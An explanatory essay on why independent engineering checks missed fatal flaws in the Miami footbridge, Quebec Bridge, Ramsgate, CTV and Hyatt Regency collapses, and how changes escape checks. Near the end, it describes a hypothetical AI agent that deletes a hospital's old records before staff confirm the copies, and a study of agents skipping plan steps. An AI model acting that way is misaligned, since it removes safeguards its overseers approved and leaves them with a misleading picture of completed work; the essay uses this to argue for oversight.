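On 10 March, transporters carried the span to its piers. They supported it some distance in from each end, so the overhanging ends pulled on members 2 and 11 instead of squeezing them. Tensioned rods inside those two members kept the concrete in compression during the move. Once the span was in place, workers loosened the rods, as FIGG had planned, and the cracks around member 11 grew at once. The crew's supervisor wrote to a manager that it had "cracked like hell" and sent photographs.

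MCM told FIGG on 12 March that some of the cracks were large and asked for an immediate response. Engineers often accept cracks up to 0.4 millimetres wide in reinforced concrete, and some of these were more than 40 times that width. On 13 March FIGG told MCM twice that there was no safety issue. FIGG's engineer of record also said so in a voicemail to a state official, who was away and did not hear it until after the collapse.

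FIGG, MCM, the university, a consultant representing the state, and Bolton Perez, the firm inspecting construction, met on the morning of 15 March. FIGG said that the bridge, which stood over live traffic, posed no safety concern, even though its analysis could not reproduce the damage and it did not know why the bridge was cracking. According to Bolton Perez's minutes, its staff told the meeting that the cracks were growing longer every day, but FIGG's version of the minutes records only small changes.

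### Why nobody reviewed the repair

FIGG's remedy was to retighten the rods in member 11. A design change would have needed an independent review, but the engineer of record argued that this was not a change because it would return the span to its earlier condition in the yard. The argument had some logic, since the span had stood in the yard for about ten days with those rods tight and only small cracks, and the damage had become much worse when workers loosened them.

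But the bridge was no longer in its earlier condition. It rested on different supports, and Ayub points out that steel pipes had braced its north end in the yard. The cracks had also permanently damaged the joint, whose upper part had started to move north, and tightening a rod could not repair that damage.

The repair was dangerous because member 11 sloped at 32 degrees. Each fully tightened rod pulled with 1,245 kilonewtons, which at that angle added about 660 kilonewtons of clamping force but also pushed the joint outwards with about 1,060. During the move, the weight of the overhanging end had pulled the joint inwards, so the outward push did no harm. Once the bridge was on its piers, its weight was already pushing the joint outwards, and the rods added to that push.

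The NTSB concluded that retightening the rods was a design change that should have had an independent review. At the morning meeting, Bolton Perez had asked for a peer review of FIGG's proposed repairs, but a crew was already preparing to tighten the rods. The crew was on the last step, or had just finished it, when the joint burst and the span fell onto the road, where some lanes were still open.

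### FIGG's defence

FIGG's main defence during the investigation was that the contractor had left the hardened deck too smooth before casting the truss members on it. Consultants hired by FIGG concluded from their own tests that the bridge would have stood if workers had roughened the surface. The state's general specifications required this roughening, but FIGG's drawings didn't mention it for this joint, although they specified a roughness of about 6 millimetres for some others.

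The NTSB found that even with a rough surface, the joint would have been too weak and could still have failed. The joint capacity the federal engineers calculated, 5,030 kilonewtons, already assumes a rough surface. FIGG may be right that a rougher joint would have survived that day, since the design figures include safety margins, but that joint would still have been far weaker than the code required.

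FIGG also argued that the bridge had more than one way to carry its load, because there were many cables in the deck and rods in the members. The NTSB accepted that this gave individual parts some reserve, but the loss of one whole member would still have brought down the span. FIGG should therefore have increased its design forces by at least 5 per cent, although that would not have prevented the failure of a joint that had to carry 1.6 times its capacity.

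### What the Board recommended and Florida changed

The NTSB recommended that Florida require reviewers of category 2 bridges to verify the design calculations for the forces at every node, and require reviewing firms to show their official letter of qualification before certifying a design. It also recommended that when structural cracks first appear during the construction of a locally managed bridge, the people in charge be required to close the bridge and the road beneath it and support the bridge's full weight. It wanted state staff to monitor and inspect locally managed bridges with uncommon designs. The NTSB also called for clearer guidance in the national bridge code on sliding forces at concrete joints and on concrete bridges with only one load path.

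In July 2019, Florida passed a law requiring its transport department to review the plans for any transport project on, under or over its land, whoever pays for it. By October, officials were drafting rules that would let them reject designs that did not meet the state's standards, and would require project teams to report dangerous cracks to them immediately. But the state had already reviewed the footbridge plans without doing any calculations, and another review of that kind could miss the same flaw.

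The recommendation on nodes addresses the calculation that nobody checked, but it adds only one item to a list, and the next unusual bridge may fail somewhere that isn't on the list. The state could also require each certificate to say what the reviewer did not analyse. If Louis Berger had written that it had not analysed the joints or the construction stages, even an official with no time to do calculations could have seen that the review was incomplete.

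### Which failure mattered most?

An independent calculation of the force on the joint would very probably have been enough alone to expose the flaw. The true force was so far above the joint's capacity that a checker could have made a sizeable error and still rejected the design. The calculation didn't require a new theory or an especially detailed model. FIGG's own software had produced a reasonable value for the force.

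More money would have helped only if it had paid for that calculation. Louis Berger's statements suggest that the $110,000 review would have included the joints, so the original fee might well have saved the bridge. But a firm can skip part of the work even when it is paid in full, and accepting a low fee doesn't oblige it to certify what it hasn't checked. The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called Louis Berger's explanation that there was not enough money "disingenuous and unconscionable". FIGG also bears some responsibility, because it negotiated the fee and deadline for a check on its own work.

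A qualified firm could also have missed the flaw if, like Louis Berger, it had modelled only the finished bridge and its members. Louis Berger's engineer knew that the joints needed an analysis and had suggested one, so ignorance does not explain the omission. More experienced reviewers might have noticed the weak joint even without that analysis, or refused to sign.

Even after the review had failed, the organisations involved could have saved lives by using their authority to stop work. Closing the road would have protected the five people who died in their cars, though not the worker on the bridge. Stopping the retightening and putting supports under the span would probably have saved all six. Bolton Perez had the authority to close the road jointly with the state and the university, and FIGG and MCM had both arranged lane closures before. In Landsberg's view, every organisation involved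 assumed the bridge was fine because the engineer of record said so.

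## What have other failure inquiries found about checks that missed the flaw?

People who could have stopped work on the Miami bridge deferred to the engineer who had designed it, while those at Quebec a century earlier had deferred to the checker.

The Quebec Bridge was meant to carry trains over the St Lawrence River on the longest span in the world. It was designed as a cantilever bridge, with one steel arm reaching from each main pier over the river and another running back to an anchorage on the shore. A shorter span was to hang between the tips of the river arms. Like the box-girder bridges of 1969 to 1971, it failed during construction. The southern half fell on 29 August 1907, and *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* reports that 75 workers died and 11 survived.

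The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traces the collapse to the lower chords, the members along the bottom edge of the shoreward arm. They buckled near the main pier under loads that the engineers should have expected during construction. Szlapka, an engineer at the contractor, the Phoenix Bridge Company, had designed the chords. The owner's consultant, the eminent New York bridge engineer Theodore Cooper, had approved them.

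### The checker who would not be checked

In 1900 Cooper recommended lengthening the main span from 488 to 549 metres, so that the piers could stand in shallower water, away from the worst of the ice. He also wanted to allow higher stresses in the steel than the original specification did. The government was helping to pay for the bridge, so it had to approve the changes.

When they reached Ottawa in 1903, the railway department's bridge engineer, R. C. Douglas, criticised the high stresses. The department's chief engineer, Collingwood Schreiber, sided with Cooper, and Douglas had no further authority over the project. But Schreiber proposed hiring another bridge engineer to examine the detailed drawings and correct them where necessary. Cooper wrote to the owner's chief engineer, "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept."

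Phoenix, the firm whose designs Cooper was checking, also lobbied against the plan so that nobody would check Cooper's work. Its chief engineer, John Deans, told Cooper that they had to stop the plan because the government's approval was supposed to be "a mere formality".

After Cooper visited Ottawa, the government dropped the idea of a second engineer. Schreiber still had to approve every plan before anyone used it, but his department treated Cooper's signature as practically final. Phoenix sent drawings to the workshop as soon as Cooper had approved them. The directors of the company that owned the bridge knew that their chief engineer, Edward Hoare, was a railway engineer who lacked the technical knowledge to challenge either of them.

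Cooper's position was weaker than it looked. He was nearly 70 and in poor health, and never visited the site while the steelwork was going up. The owner gave him no staff, so he paid assistants out of a fee that the Royal Commission considered too small even for his own services. He examined the drawings painstakingly and did much work that a junior could have done. This left him no time to question the data and theories behind the design, the part of the job that most needed his experience.

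### A bridge heavier than its design

A bridge designer has to assume the bridge's total weight before choosing the size of each member. Once the members are drawn, the designer can calculate the weight from the drawings, correct the assumption, and repeat until the assumed and calculated weights agree. A good first guess may be enough for an ordinary bridge, but the Quebec Bridge was far outside anyone's experience. With the same load per metre, a span an eighth longer has to resist about 27 per cent more bending, and the extra steel this requires adds more weight.

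In April 1904 Szlapka told Hoare that the bridge would weigh no more than about 28,400 tonnes. The steelwork came to about 33,600 tonnes, 18 per cent more. The money had arrived in 1903 after three years of near inactivity, and in the rush that followed, neither Phoenix nor Cooper revised the assumed weights.

Cooper did check the loads in a limited way. In May 1904 Szlapka gave him a diagram of the loads along the bridge and assured him that good people had estimated them carefully. Cooper added up the loads, subtracted an allowance for the floor and timber, and found that the remainder covered the estimated weight of the structure. But this could only show that the diagram matched the estimate, which was itself in doubt. The two would have matched just as well if both were far too low.

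By early 1905 the drawings of the shoreward arm were nearly complete, and an engineer could have calculated its weight to within about 2 per cent. There is no evidence that anyone did. At that point Phoenix had made only a small part of the steelwork and erected none of it. Cooper learned that the bridge was heavier than assumed in February 1906, when an inspector's report listed how much steel had gone into it. By then six panels of the arm were standing. Cooper estimated that stresses would be 7 to 10 per cent higher than planned, judged this safe, and let the work continue.

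The Royal Commission found that the chords failed because they were badly designed and that the extra weight hastened the collapse, though the weight error is often given as the cause. It also found that the weight error alone was serious enough to have condemned the bridge, even with sound chords.

In 1907 engineers did not know enough about how large steel columns behave to design such chords economically, so a second expert reviewer might have approved them too, unless the reviewer had insisted on tests. But any patient reviewer with a set of drawings could have recalculated the weight. Douglas, whom Schreiber overruled, had already objected to the high stresses, which the Royal Commission later found to be higher than any established by past practice.

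The commissioners thought Cooper's record justified the complete confidence that everyone placed in him, and that the most competent engineers of the time would have endorsed putting one experienced man in charge. But they also thought it always desirable to have several engineers advise on the unproven features of a novel design. Their view on using several advisers seems the better guide. Cooper's record was a good reason to hire him, but it was not evidence that he had checked the weight of this bridge, and his involvement produced what the commissioners called "a false feeling of security".

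### The Ramsgate walkway

On 14 September 1994 a new elevated walkway at the port of Ramsgate, in Kent, dropped about 9 metres as passengers used it to board a ferry. Six people died and seven were seriously injured. Two related Swedish companies had designed and built the walkway, and Lloyd's Register, an organisation best known for certifying ships, had approved the design.

The seaward end of the walkway rested on a floating pontoon, which rose and fell with the tide and rolled. The walkway had two feet at each end and was too stiff to twist much, so it behaved like a four-legged table on an uneven floor. If the four feet of a table share its weight equally, each carries a quarter. If one foot loses contact with the floor, the two next to it carry half the weight each, twice their normal share. The designers had not properly allowed for the pontoon's rolling. The load on the feet kept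 changing, and a weld at one of the seaward feet cracked through fatigue and broke.

This was a conceptual mistake. Each foot can pass a strength check for a quarter of the load, so to find the mistake, the checker has to ask how the walkway will move and whether its supports allow that movement.

Chapman (1998), in *Collapse of the Ramsgate Walkway*, attributes the collapse to "similar conceptual misunderstandings", so more than one party seems to have misread the structure in much the same way. If Lloyd's Register was one of them, its approval reflected a shared error like those at Sleipner A, but a less excusable one, because nobody needed an advanced computer model to see that a floating pontoon rolls.

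The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the port, Lloyd's Register and the two Swedish companies. The Independent reported that the prosecution also alleged inferior steel and bad workmanship, so a correct design would not have removed every danger. According to the newspaper, the judge found "gross errors" of design by the Swedish companies and "gross negligence" by Lloyd's Register's employees. The port bore a much smaller share of the responsibility.

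The Irish Times' *£1.7m fines over ferry deaths* reports fines of £1 million for the Swedish companies, £500,000 for Lloyd's Register and £200,000 for the port. The total was a record. A minister said in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1998) that Lloyd's Register and the port had paid, but that attempts to enforce the fines against the Swedish companies had failed. Lloyd's Register, the certifier, had therefore paid the most, although the judge had fined the Swedish designers twice as much.

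New York's building code leaves the engineer of record solely responsible, but at Ramsgate the certifier committed a criminal offence of its own by checking so badly. The port's conviction also shows that hiring a respected certifier may not be enough to meet a client's duty to the public. HSE's *Linkspans and walkways* explains that, after the collapse, a construction research association published guidance for ports that buy, run and maintain such structures.

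### A council engineer's letter in Christchurch

The Canterbury Television (CTV) building, a six-storey office block in Christchurch, New Zealand, collapsed in the earthquake of 22 February 2011, killing 115 people. David Harding designed it in 1986 while working for Alan Reay's small engineering firm. He had never designed a building of this kind alone from the start.

The building was unusually lopsided because most of its resistance to sideways forces came from a stiff concrete tower, which held the lifts and stairs and stood outside the north wall. In an earthquake, a building like this tends to twist around its stiffest part. The floors also have to pass most of the sideways force into the tower, so the joints between the floors and the tower are critical.

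The city council received the structural drawings on 26 August 1986. The next day Graeme Tapper, the deputy buildings engineer, wrote to Reay's firm asking for the calculations and listing problems on more than a dozen sheets. One item was the "floor connection to shear wall system", the joint between the floors and the tower. Harding sent amended drawings on 5 September, and Tapper signed off the structure five days later. The joint in the approved drawings did not comply with the city's building bylaw.

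*Canterbury Television Building (CTV)*, Volume 6 of the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's final report, examines how this happened. Peter Nichols, who had earlier held Tapper's post, testified that he used to have between a few hours and a few days to check a large project, without a computer. Tapper's superior, Bryan Bluck, had told staff that they could rely on a qualified designer's expertise for assurance that a design met the standard. When a design caused concern, Bluck usually invited the designer in to discuss it.

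Tapper and Bluck had both died before the earthquake, so the most important evidence was second-hand. Nichols recalled hearing that the two had quarrelled over the structure of a new building. When he went to look at it, he happened to meet Bluck in the street outside, who said he had also had misgivings but Reay had convinced him they were unfounded. Patricia Tapper, Graeme Tapper's widow, testified that it was the only building her husband ever talked about at home. She said he had feared it would not be strong enough in an earthquake and had felt under "huge pressure" from Bluck to approve it.

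The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission believed both witnesses. It found that Reay had probably met Bluck between 5 and 10 September and convinced him the concerns were unfounded. It also found that Bluck had more likely directed Tapper to sign than persuaded him. It concluded the council should not have issued the permit, and that Reay's involvement had contributed to the mistake "at least to some extent".

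Reay said he had not looked at the structural drawings in 1986. Bluck was therefore relying on the assurance of an engineer who was experienced but did not know the design. The engineer who knew the design lacked the experience. Tapper was experienced and had looked at the drawings, but he did not make the final decision.

### What remains in dispute about the CTV building

Reay told the inquiry that he could not remember any involvement in the permit, did not believe the conversation with Bluck had happened, and had never gone to Bluck to override Tapper. The commissioners preferred the evidence of the other witnesses, who had clear memories, but accepted that they could not know exactly what the engineers had discussed or how much convincing Bluck had needed.

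Nobody can be certain what Tapper saw, either, because the drawings he first reviewed have not survived. Harding and Reay thought he had an incomplete set and was mostly pointing out missing details. In that case, "floor connection" might have been a request to finish a drawing rather than a warning about an earthquake. The commissioners thought it more likely than not that Tapper had recognised the joint as non-compliant, and Patricia Tapper's evidence fits that reading. Still, a few words in a long list mostly about matters such as handrails and weld sizes were a weak way to record a concern about whether the building would stand up. If Tapper had written that the joint was too weak and he would not approve it, Bluck would have had to answer that point or overrule it in writing.

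Later proceedings have settled only part of this. In 2022 a committee of the engineers' professional body dismissed an allegation that Reay had put inappropriate pressure on the council. That does not contradict the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission, because an engineer can persuade an official of something false without acting improperly. In *Disciplinary Committee Decision*, McMenamin, Hughes and colleagues (2024) upheld a separate complaint that Reay had known of Harding's inexperience and failed to supervise him adequately, and fined Reay NZ$750, the most the rules allowed. The timeline from Engineering New Zealand (2024) shows that the police decided in 2017 not to prosecute, and that Reay asked a court to review the disciplinary decision but the court had not set a hearing date by December 2025.

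### Inquiries see only the failures

All three of these checks failed, as did those at Sleipner A and Miami. We can learn almost nothing from these cases about how often checks fail, because governments do not set up public inquiries into structures that have not failed.

Suppose that 500 designs each contain a serious mistake, and that one in 50 of the mistakes that checkers miss causes a collapse. If checkers find 90 per cent of the mistakes, they miss 50 and one structure collapses. If they find 10 per cent, they miss 450 and nine collapse. Checkers find nine times as many mistakes in the first case, but in both cases every inquiry into a collapse will find a check that missed the flaw.

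The same problem affects the explanations. Quebec had an overworked consultant whom nobody dared to question, but many bridges that are still standing may have had one too. An inquiry can deal with this only by also looking at successes, and the Royal Commission on the Quebec Bridge did some of that. It compared the bridge's specifications and organisation with those of other large cantilever bridges. It also noted that companies quite often appointed chief engineers who, like Hoare, lacked specialist knowledge, and that Phoenix followed usual practice when it put no senior engineer in charge on site. Those arrangements were probably unwise for a bridge of this size, but they cannot by themselves explain why it fell.

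Inquiries are much better at establishing what a particular check consisted of. Even without a representative sample of checks, we can see that Cooper's calculation could not have exposed a low estimate of the bridge's weight, however many other bridges he had checked successfully.

### Errors that checkers did catch

The inquiry records also show checks that caught errors. At Quebec, shop inspectors kept long lists of errors they found in the steelwork, and Cooper once stopped work on site until the contractor had corrected a fault. But the inspectors' job was only to compare the steel with the drawings, and the commissioners found that the steel was good and the serious defects were in the design.

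Christchurch's council also caught a fire safety problem. Tapper's letter pointed out that the steel decking under the CTV building's concrete floors would not have enough support in a fire, so Harding added reinforcement that let the concrete hold itself up without the decking. The letter led to better fire safety but did not get the joint with the tower corrected.

Another engineer, John Hare, did find that joint in January 1990, 21 years before the earthquake. He was reviewing the building for a prospective buyer and noticed how poorly the floors were tied to the tower. Reay then looked at the structural drawings and saw the defect. Builders later strengthened the connection with steel bars on some of the upper floors. It may have helped that Hare's client would lose money if he missed a flaw, and that Hare had nothing to gain from approving the building quickly. But the building had other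 serious weaknesses, and it still collapsed.

Engineers have tried to collect such cases more widely. *Practical examples of successful design review* (Brehm, Wetzel and colleagues, 2019) uses realistic cases of reviews that worked to identify what makes reviewing difficult and how to improve it. In Britain, engineers can report failures, near misses and other safety concerns to CROSS, a confidential reporting scheme. Its experts remove identifying details and publish the reports with comments, so that other firms can look for the same mistake. Confidentiality matters because a caught error is embarrassing for the designer, and the checker may want to work with that designer again.

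Both sources can show that reviewers catch dangerous errors before construction, and what kinds, but not what share they catch. Brehm and colleagues chose examples in which the review had succeeded, which is the opposite of an inquiry's bias. CROSS depends on people volunteering reports, so it has the same weakness as Fraczek's survey of concrete errors. An increase in reports could mean that designers were making more mistakes, checkers were finding more of them, or engineers had become more willing to report. Combining the two sources doesn't solve the problem, and they are not entirely separate, since Alastair Soane, one of Brehm's co-authors, ran CROSS for many years.

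In *Design Review as a Powerful Tool to Address Human Factors*, Brehm and Hertle (2020) call design review, together with control of the construction work, the most effective way to remove human errors. They may well be right, but a collection of successful reviews can't establish this without a comparison with other remedies, such as better training or more time for the designer.

They also discuss how review affects the designer's own decisions, which a count of caught errors leaves out. A designer who expects a strict reviewer may take more care, so the reviewer finds less. If the designer instead leaves mistakes for the reviewer, as Ian Anderson complained that applicants to British councils did, the reviewer will catch more errors even though the finished buildings are no safer.

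## How do changes made after a check escape it?

A checker can only examine the design as it stands on the day of the check, and designs keep changing until the structure is finished. After the checker of the two-storey office has signed, the fabricator finds one of the joints awkward to make and proposes a simpler one. A supplier runs out of 20-millimetre bolts and sends 16-millimetre ones of the same steel, which have 36 per cent less area. A plumber finds a beam in the way of a pipe and cuts a hole through it. All three are solving real problems, but none of them has the calculations that would show whether the solution is safe. The signed certificate stays in the project file, though it no longer describes the building under construction.

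Large changes, such as the lengthened span at Quebec, at least attract attention. A small change may reach the designer as a phone call, or as one line on a drawing in a large batch.

### What a stamp on a shop drawing means

American structural engineers often leave the design of some steel joints to the fabricator. The engineer states the forces, and the fabricator chooses bolts, welds and plates that suit its workshop. This works well for ordinary joints. Someone without an engineering qualification can design a simple joint by following the steel industry's manual (Smith, 1988, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*). But a joint needs an engineer if it carries unusual loads, and may need one if its failure would bring down the structure.

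The fabricator's choices appear on the shop drawings, which the designer's firm reviews and stamps. Bernhardt (2016), in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, describes this review as a way to confirm that the fabricator has understood the design, and warns engineers not to rely on it to find the designer's own errors. A stamp therefore usually means that someone found the shop drawing consistent with the design drawing, not that anyone recalculated the strength of the joints.

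Comparing the fabricator's drawing with the design drawing won't reveal a weak joint that the fabricator copied from the design. If the design drawing leaves a joint unfinished, the reviewer has nothing to compare the fabricator's version with. The reviewer's stamp looks the same whether they spent an hour on the joint or only read the steel sizes.

The law can hold engineers responsible for more than they meant to approve. Under the Missouri statute that Smith applied, an engineer who sealed any of a project's plans became responsible for all of the project's engineering, including shop drawings that another company prepared later. The engineer could avoid this only by disclaiming particular documents in writing.

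### One rod or two

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, during a dance. The collapse killed 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year.

Three walkways crossed the lobby, at the second, third and fourth floors. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. Hollow steel beams ran across the underside of each walkway and hung from the roof on steel rods. Each rod passed through a hole near the end of a beam, and the beam rested on a nut and washer beneath it.

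In the original design, six long rods each ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor walkway. Each rod needed a nut partway up, so workers would have had to cut a screw thread along about 9 metres of the rod to get the nut into place. The fabricator, Havens Steel, proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. One would run from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other from a point about 100 millimetres further in on the same beam down to the second floor.

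In the original design, the weight of the second-floor walkway passed from its beam through a nut into the rod, and up the rod to the roof. The rod went through the fourth-floor beam without resting on it, so the nut under that beam held up only the fourth-floor walkway. With two rods, the lower rod transferred the weight of the second-floor walkway to the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam had to hold up both walkways.

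Two people hanging from one rope each need enough grip to hold their own weight. If the lower person lets go of the rope and holds the other's ankles instead, the rope carries the same load as before, but the upper person's hands have to hold twice as much. The forces in the Hyatt's rods were also the same in both designs, so an engineer who considered only the rods would have found nothing wrong.

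The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, tested replicas of the joint and parts of the wreckage. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, give these figures for each fourth-floor joint, in kilonewtons:

| | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Load the joint had to be designed for | 90 | 181 |
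| Capacity required, with a safety factor of 1.67 | 151 | 302 |
| Average capacity estimated from tests | 91 | 83 |
| Capacity as a share of the requirement | 60% | 27% |

The original joint was already inadequate, because it was supposed to have a safety margin but would have failed at almost exactly its intended load. The change doubled the load on the joint and slightly reduced its capacity.

Marshall and colleagues estimated that the most heavily loaded joint carried at most 95 kilonewtons when the two walkways fell, with no more than 63 people on them. About 79 kilonewtons of that came from the walkways' own weight, so the joints could barely hold up the walkways when empty. With continuous rods, a joint would have carried half of that weight plus, at worst, the whole load from the people, or about 56 kilonewtons in total. The walkways would have violated the building code, but they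 would not have collapsed during the dance.

The third-floor walkway kept its original arrangement and did not fall, though its joints had only about 53 per cent of the required capacity. A reviewer who checked only what Havens changed would have had no reason to examine that walkway.

### How the joint got through

Several people had a chance to find the problem, starting before Havens proposed the change. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E., testified that he had intended Havens to design the joints. But according to Smith, the drawings appeared to show a finished joint, and they left out loads that had been on Duncan's preliminary sketches. Havens assumed the engineers had designed the joint. Rechtien (2014), in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, points out that either company could have designed it, but neither did because the drawings were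 ambiguous.

Bernhardt, who relies on a chronology by the engineer Gregory Luth, adds that the first project engineer and senior designer had left G.C.E. early in the design. Havens had also passed its incomplete shop drawings to an outside firm, which made the same assumption about the joint. By then, the people who knew what remained to be designed were no longer working on the drawings.

The next chance to catch the change was a telephone call, but accounts differ on whether it took place. According to Texas A&M University's teaching case *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, Havens testified that it phoned G.C.E. to get the change approved, but G.C.E. denied receiving the call. In Bernhardt's account, G.C.E.'s project manager approved the two rods on condition that Havens submit a formal change request, but Havens never submitted one. Smith's opinion states that Duncan approved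 the proposal and later assured the architect that it was sound. G.C.E. maintained that the architect had asked only about the appearance of the new rods, but the court found that the architect had asked about safety.

Havens put the change on its shop drawings, which makes the dispute over the call less important. G.C.E. received 42 of the drawings on 16 February 1979 and returned them, stamped, on 26 February.

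A G.C.E. technician comparing the sizes and materials on the drawings with the design noticed that one rod had become two. The technician asked Duncan about the change and about the strength of the steel in the rods. Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of such joints, but Duncan did not review this one or sketch how its parts fitted together. Ten days was perhaps too short to review 42 drawings carefully, but sketching the forces on this joint, which the technician had already pointed out, would have taken only a few minutes.

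### The check after the roof fell

On 14 October 1979, while the hotel was still under construction, about 250 square metres of the lobby roof collapsed. Poor workmanship in the roof caused the collapse. The walkways were not involved, but the accident gave everyone a reason to look at the steel again.

The owner hired a separate engineering firm to investigate. According to Texas A&M University, the inspection contract dealt mainly with the cause of the roof collapse and did not require the inspectors to check any other part of the design, including the walkways.

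G.C.E. had a broader task. The owner and architect asked it to check the design of the whole lobby for an extra fee, and the construction manager specifically asked it to inspect the walkways and their joints. Jack Gillum, G.C.E.'s president and the engineer of record, promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm then reported that it had "checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory", but according to Smith's opinion, it had checked only the steel in the roof.

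The owner therefore had two reassuring documents, a roof investigation that had not covered the walkways and a report that wrongly claimed to have covered them. A reader could have learned the investigation's limits from its contract, but the owner would have had to ask for the calculations to discover that the report's claim was false.

Workers may also have had doubts. The architect's site log for 30 October 1979 includes a report that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team inspecting the lobby's connections. The entry doesn't include the comment, so we can't know whether anyone had noticed a problem with the joint or the fitters were just nervous after the roof collapse.

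*Hyatt Failure from the Perspective of a Forensic Engineer* (2000) calculates that the walkways' own weight was enough to bend the steel at the joints permanently, and asks why nobody noticed. The damage may have been hard to see, so the year before the collapse may not have been the missed opportunity the paper suggests. City officials reviewed the walkways for fire safety in 1978, and builders then enclosed the steel in gypsum board to protect it. The gypsum board was a sensible response to the fire review, but it may have hidden the evidence that another check had failed.

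### What the engineers said, and what Missouri found

Gillum's main defence was that he had followed local custom, since engineers in the area regularly left joints to fabricators. He testified that he could not accept responsibility for drawings by people he had no authority to direct. G.C.E. had asked the owner three times to pay for a representative on site, but the owner had refused because of the cost. Bernhardt thinks an engineer on site might have noticed the joint. The project was also rushed, and construction often started on parts of the building before their design was complete.

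A state commission heard the case for 27 days and found Duncan and Gillum guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as conscious indifference to a professional duty. The licensing board then revoked both engineers' licences and G.C.E.'s certificate. Smith and two other appeal judges upheld the revocations, ruling that custom could not override a statute that made the engineer responsible. They reversed one finding of misconduct against Gillum, about the check after the roof collapse, because the board had not included it in the complaint, although they thought the evidence fully supported it. Bernhardt reports that a grand jury found no evidence that the design professionals had broken the law.

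The engineers' account explains fairly well how a joint could go through two companies without anyone designing it, but it is much less convincing about what followed. The custom of leaving joints to fabricators does not explain why Duncan dismissed the technician's question, or why the firm reported on walkways it had not checked. If G.C.E. had approved the two rods only on condition of a formal request, it had reason to withhold its stamp when the shop drawings arrived showing the rods with no request attached.

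*Engineering Process Failure* (2000) blames an "ill-considered change of an ill-defined structural detail", which fairly divides the fault between the change and the original drawing. Smith similarly notes that the errors in the original drawings might not have been critical if someone had reviewed the shop drawings properly.

### How the British road standard treats a change

CG 300 ties the approval to a particular version of the design. Under National Highways' rules, the agreed approval in principle becomes invalid if the designer deviates from it. The designer must then submit a revision with the additions and deletions clearly marked, and both designer and checker must sign it. If construction hasn't started within three years of the approval, the designer must review and resubmit it even if the design is unchanged.

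The rules continue to apply during construction. A works examiner, an organisation that independently examines the contractor's work, must tell the approving authority about any design amendment with structural implications. The designer adds the amendment to the approval in principle, and the designer and checker revise their certificates. The authority must accept these documents before erection begins. National Highways also recommends this procedure when the contractor's erection method would leave stresses in the finished structure that differ from those the designer expected. The public cannot normally use the structure until the authority has accepted a further certificate covering its construction.

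Under these rules, Havens's two-rod design would have needed a revised check certificate before anyone lifted the walkways into place. The checker would have had to calculate the new joint independently, and would have found a load of 181 kilonewtons on a joint that could hold 83. The checker would probably then have examined the original joint too, since it relied on the same beam and nut.

The procedure is weak because it can start only after somebody recognises that a change has "structural implications". Duncan thought two rods were basically the same as one, and the designer of the Florida footbridge argued that retightening its rods was not a change. The authority can't easily correct such a judgement, because without the detailed drawings it will not notice when a joint shown on them changes.

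A stricter rule would send every change to certain parts straight to the checker, so that the designer no longer decides alone which changes matter enough to check. The list of parts could start with any joint whose failure would bring down the structure. Some of these checks would be pointless, such as when a fabricator corrects a spelling mistake on a drawing of one of these joints, but a checker can dismiss a change like that in seconds.

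### When an AI agent revises the plan

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer's file system. It usually has to revise its plan as it works, because commands fail and files are not in the expected places. An agent can make hundreds of changes in an afternoon, while a construction project may produce a few a week.

In the AI-written plan for moving a hospital's records, the agent copies them one ward at a time and keeps each ward's old records until staff confirm that the new ones work. Halfway through, the new storage fills up, and the agent makes room by deleting the old records of a ward it has already copied, before staff have confirmed the new ones. It then completes every copy in the plan. Someone comparing the finished work with the list of wards would find nothing missing, even though the agent removed the safeguard that persuaded the hospital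 to approve the plan.

Having a person review every revision would be safe but impractical. If the agent made 200 revisions and each took five minutes to review, the work would take nearly 17 hours. Most of the revisions would be harmless, such as retrying a failed copy. A more useful test is whether a revision affects anything the checker relied on when approving the plan. Copying two wards in a different order normally would not, but it would if the checker had approved the plan because the emergency department came last.

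The test requires the approver to write down what the approval depends on, as in an approval in principle, and someone other than the agent to apply it. An agent that has just found a way round an obstacle is in Duncan's position and may well describe the new method as basically the same as the old one.

### How often agents depart from their instructions

The most direct evidence comes from software repair. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix faults in real programs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix the code, and test the fix, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. Liu and colleagues call such plans "advisory", and suggest that their influence may fade as error messages and file contents pile up in the model's working text.

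Compliance varied with the model running the agent. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the fault. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added stages, but often left them out or did them in the wrong order. Devstral-small followed the four stages in order but added others. Compliance was 13 per cent lower on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and helped it fix more faults. None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

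Liu and colleagues score compliance from 0 to 1 by combining the share of stages the agent completed, the share it completed in the right order, and a penalty for added stages. By their formula, an agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result without testing scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. An agent that completes all four stages in order and adds a harmless fifth scores 0.93. The score is useful for comparing models, but someone who had approved a plan because of its tests would consider the first run a complete failure.

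Some departures from a plan improve on it. Liu and colleagues found that a poor plan produced worse results than no plan, and that some agents adapted the plan to the difficulty of the problem. Similarly, a fabricator may depart from a drawing to strengthen a weak joint. But someone has to notice and examine a departure to tell whether it is an improvement.

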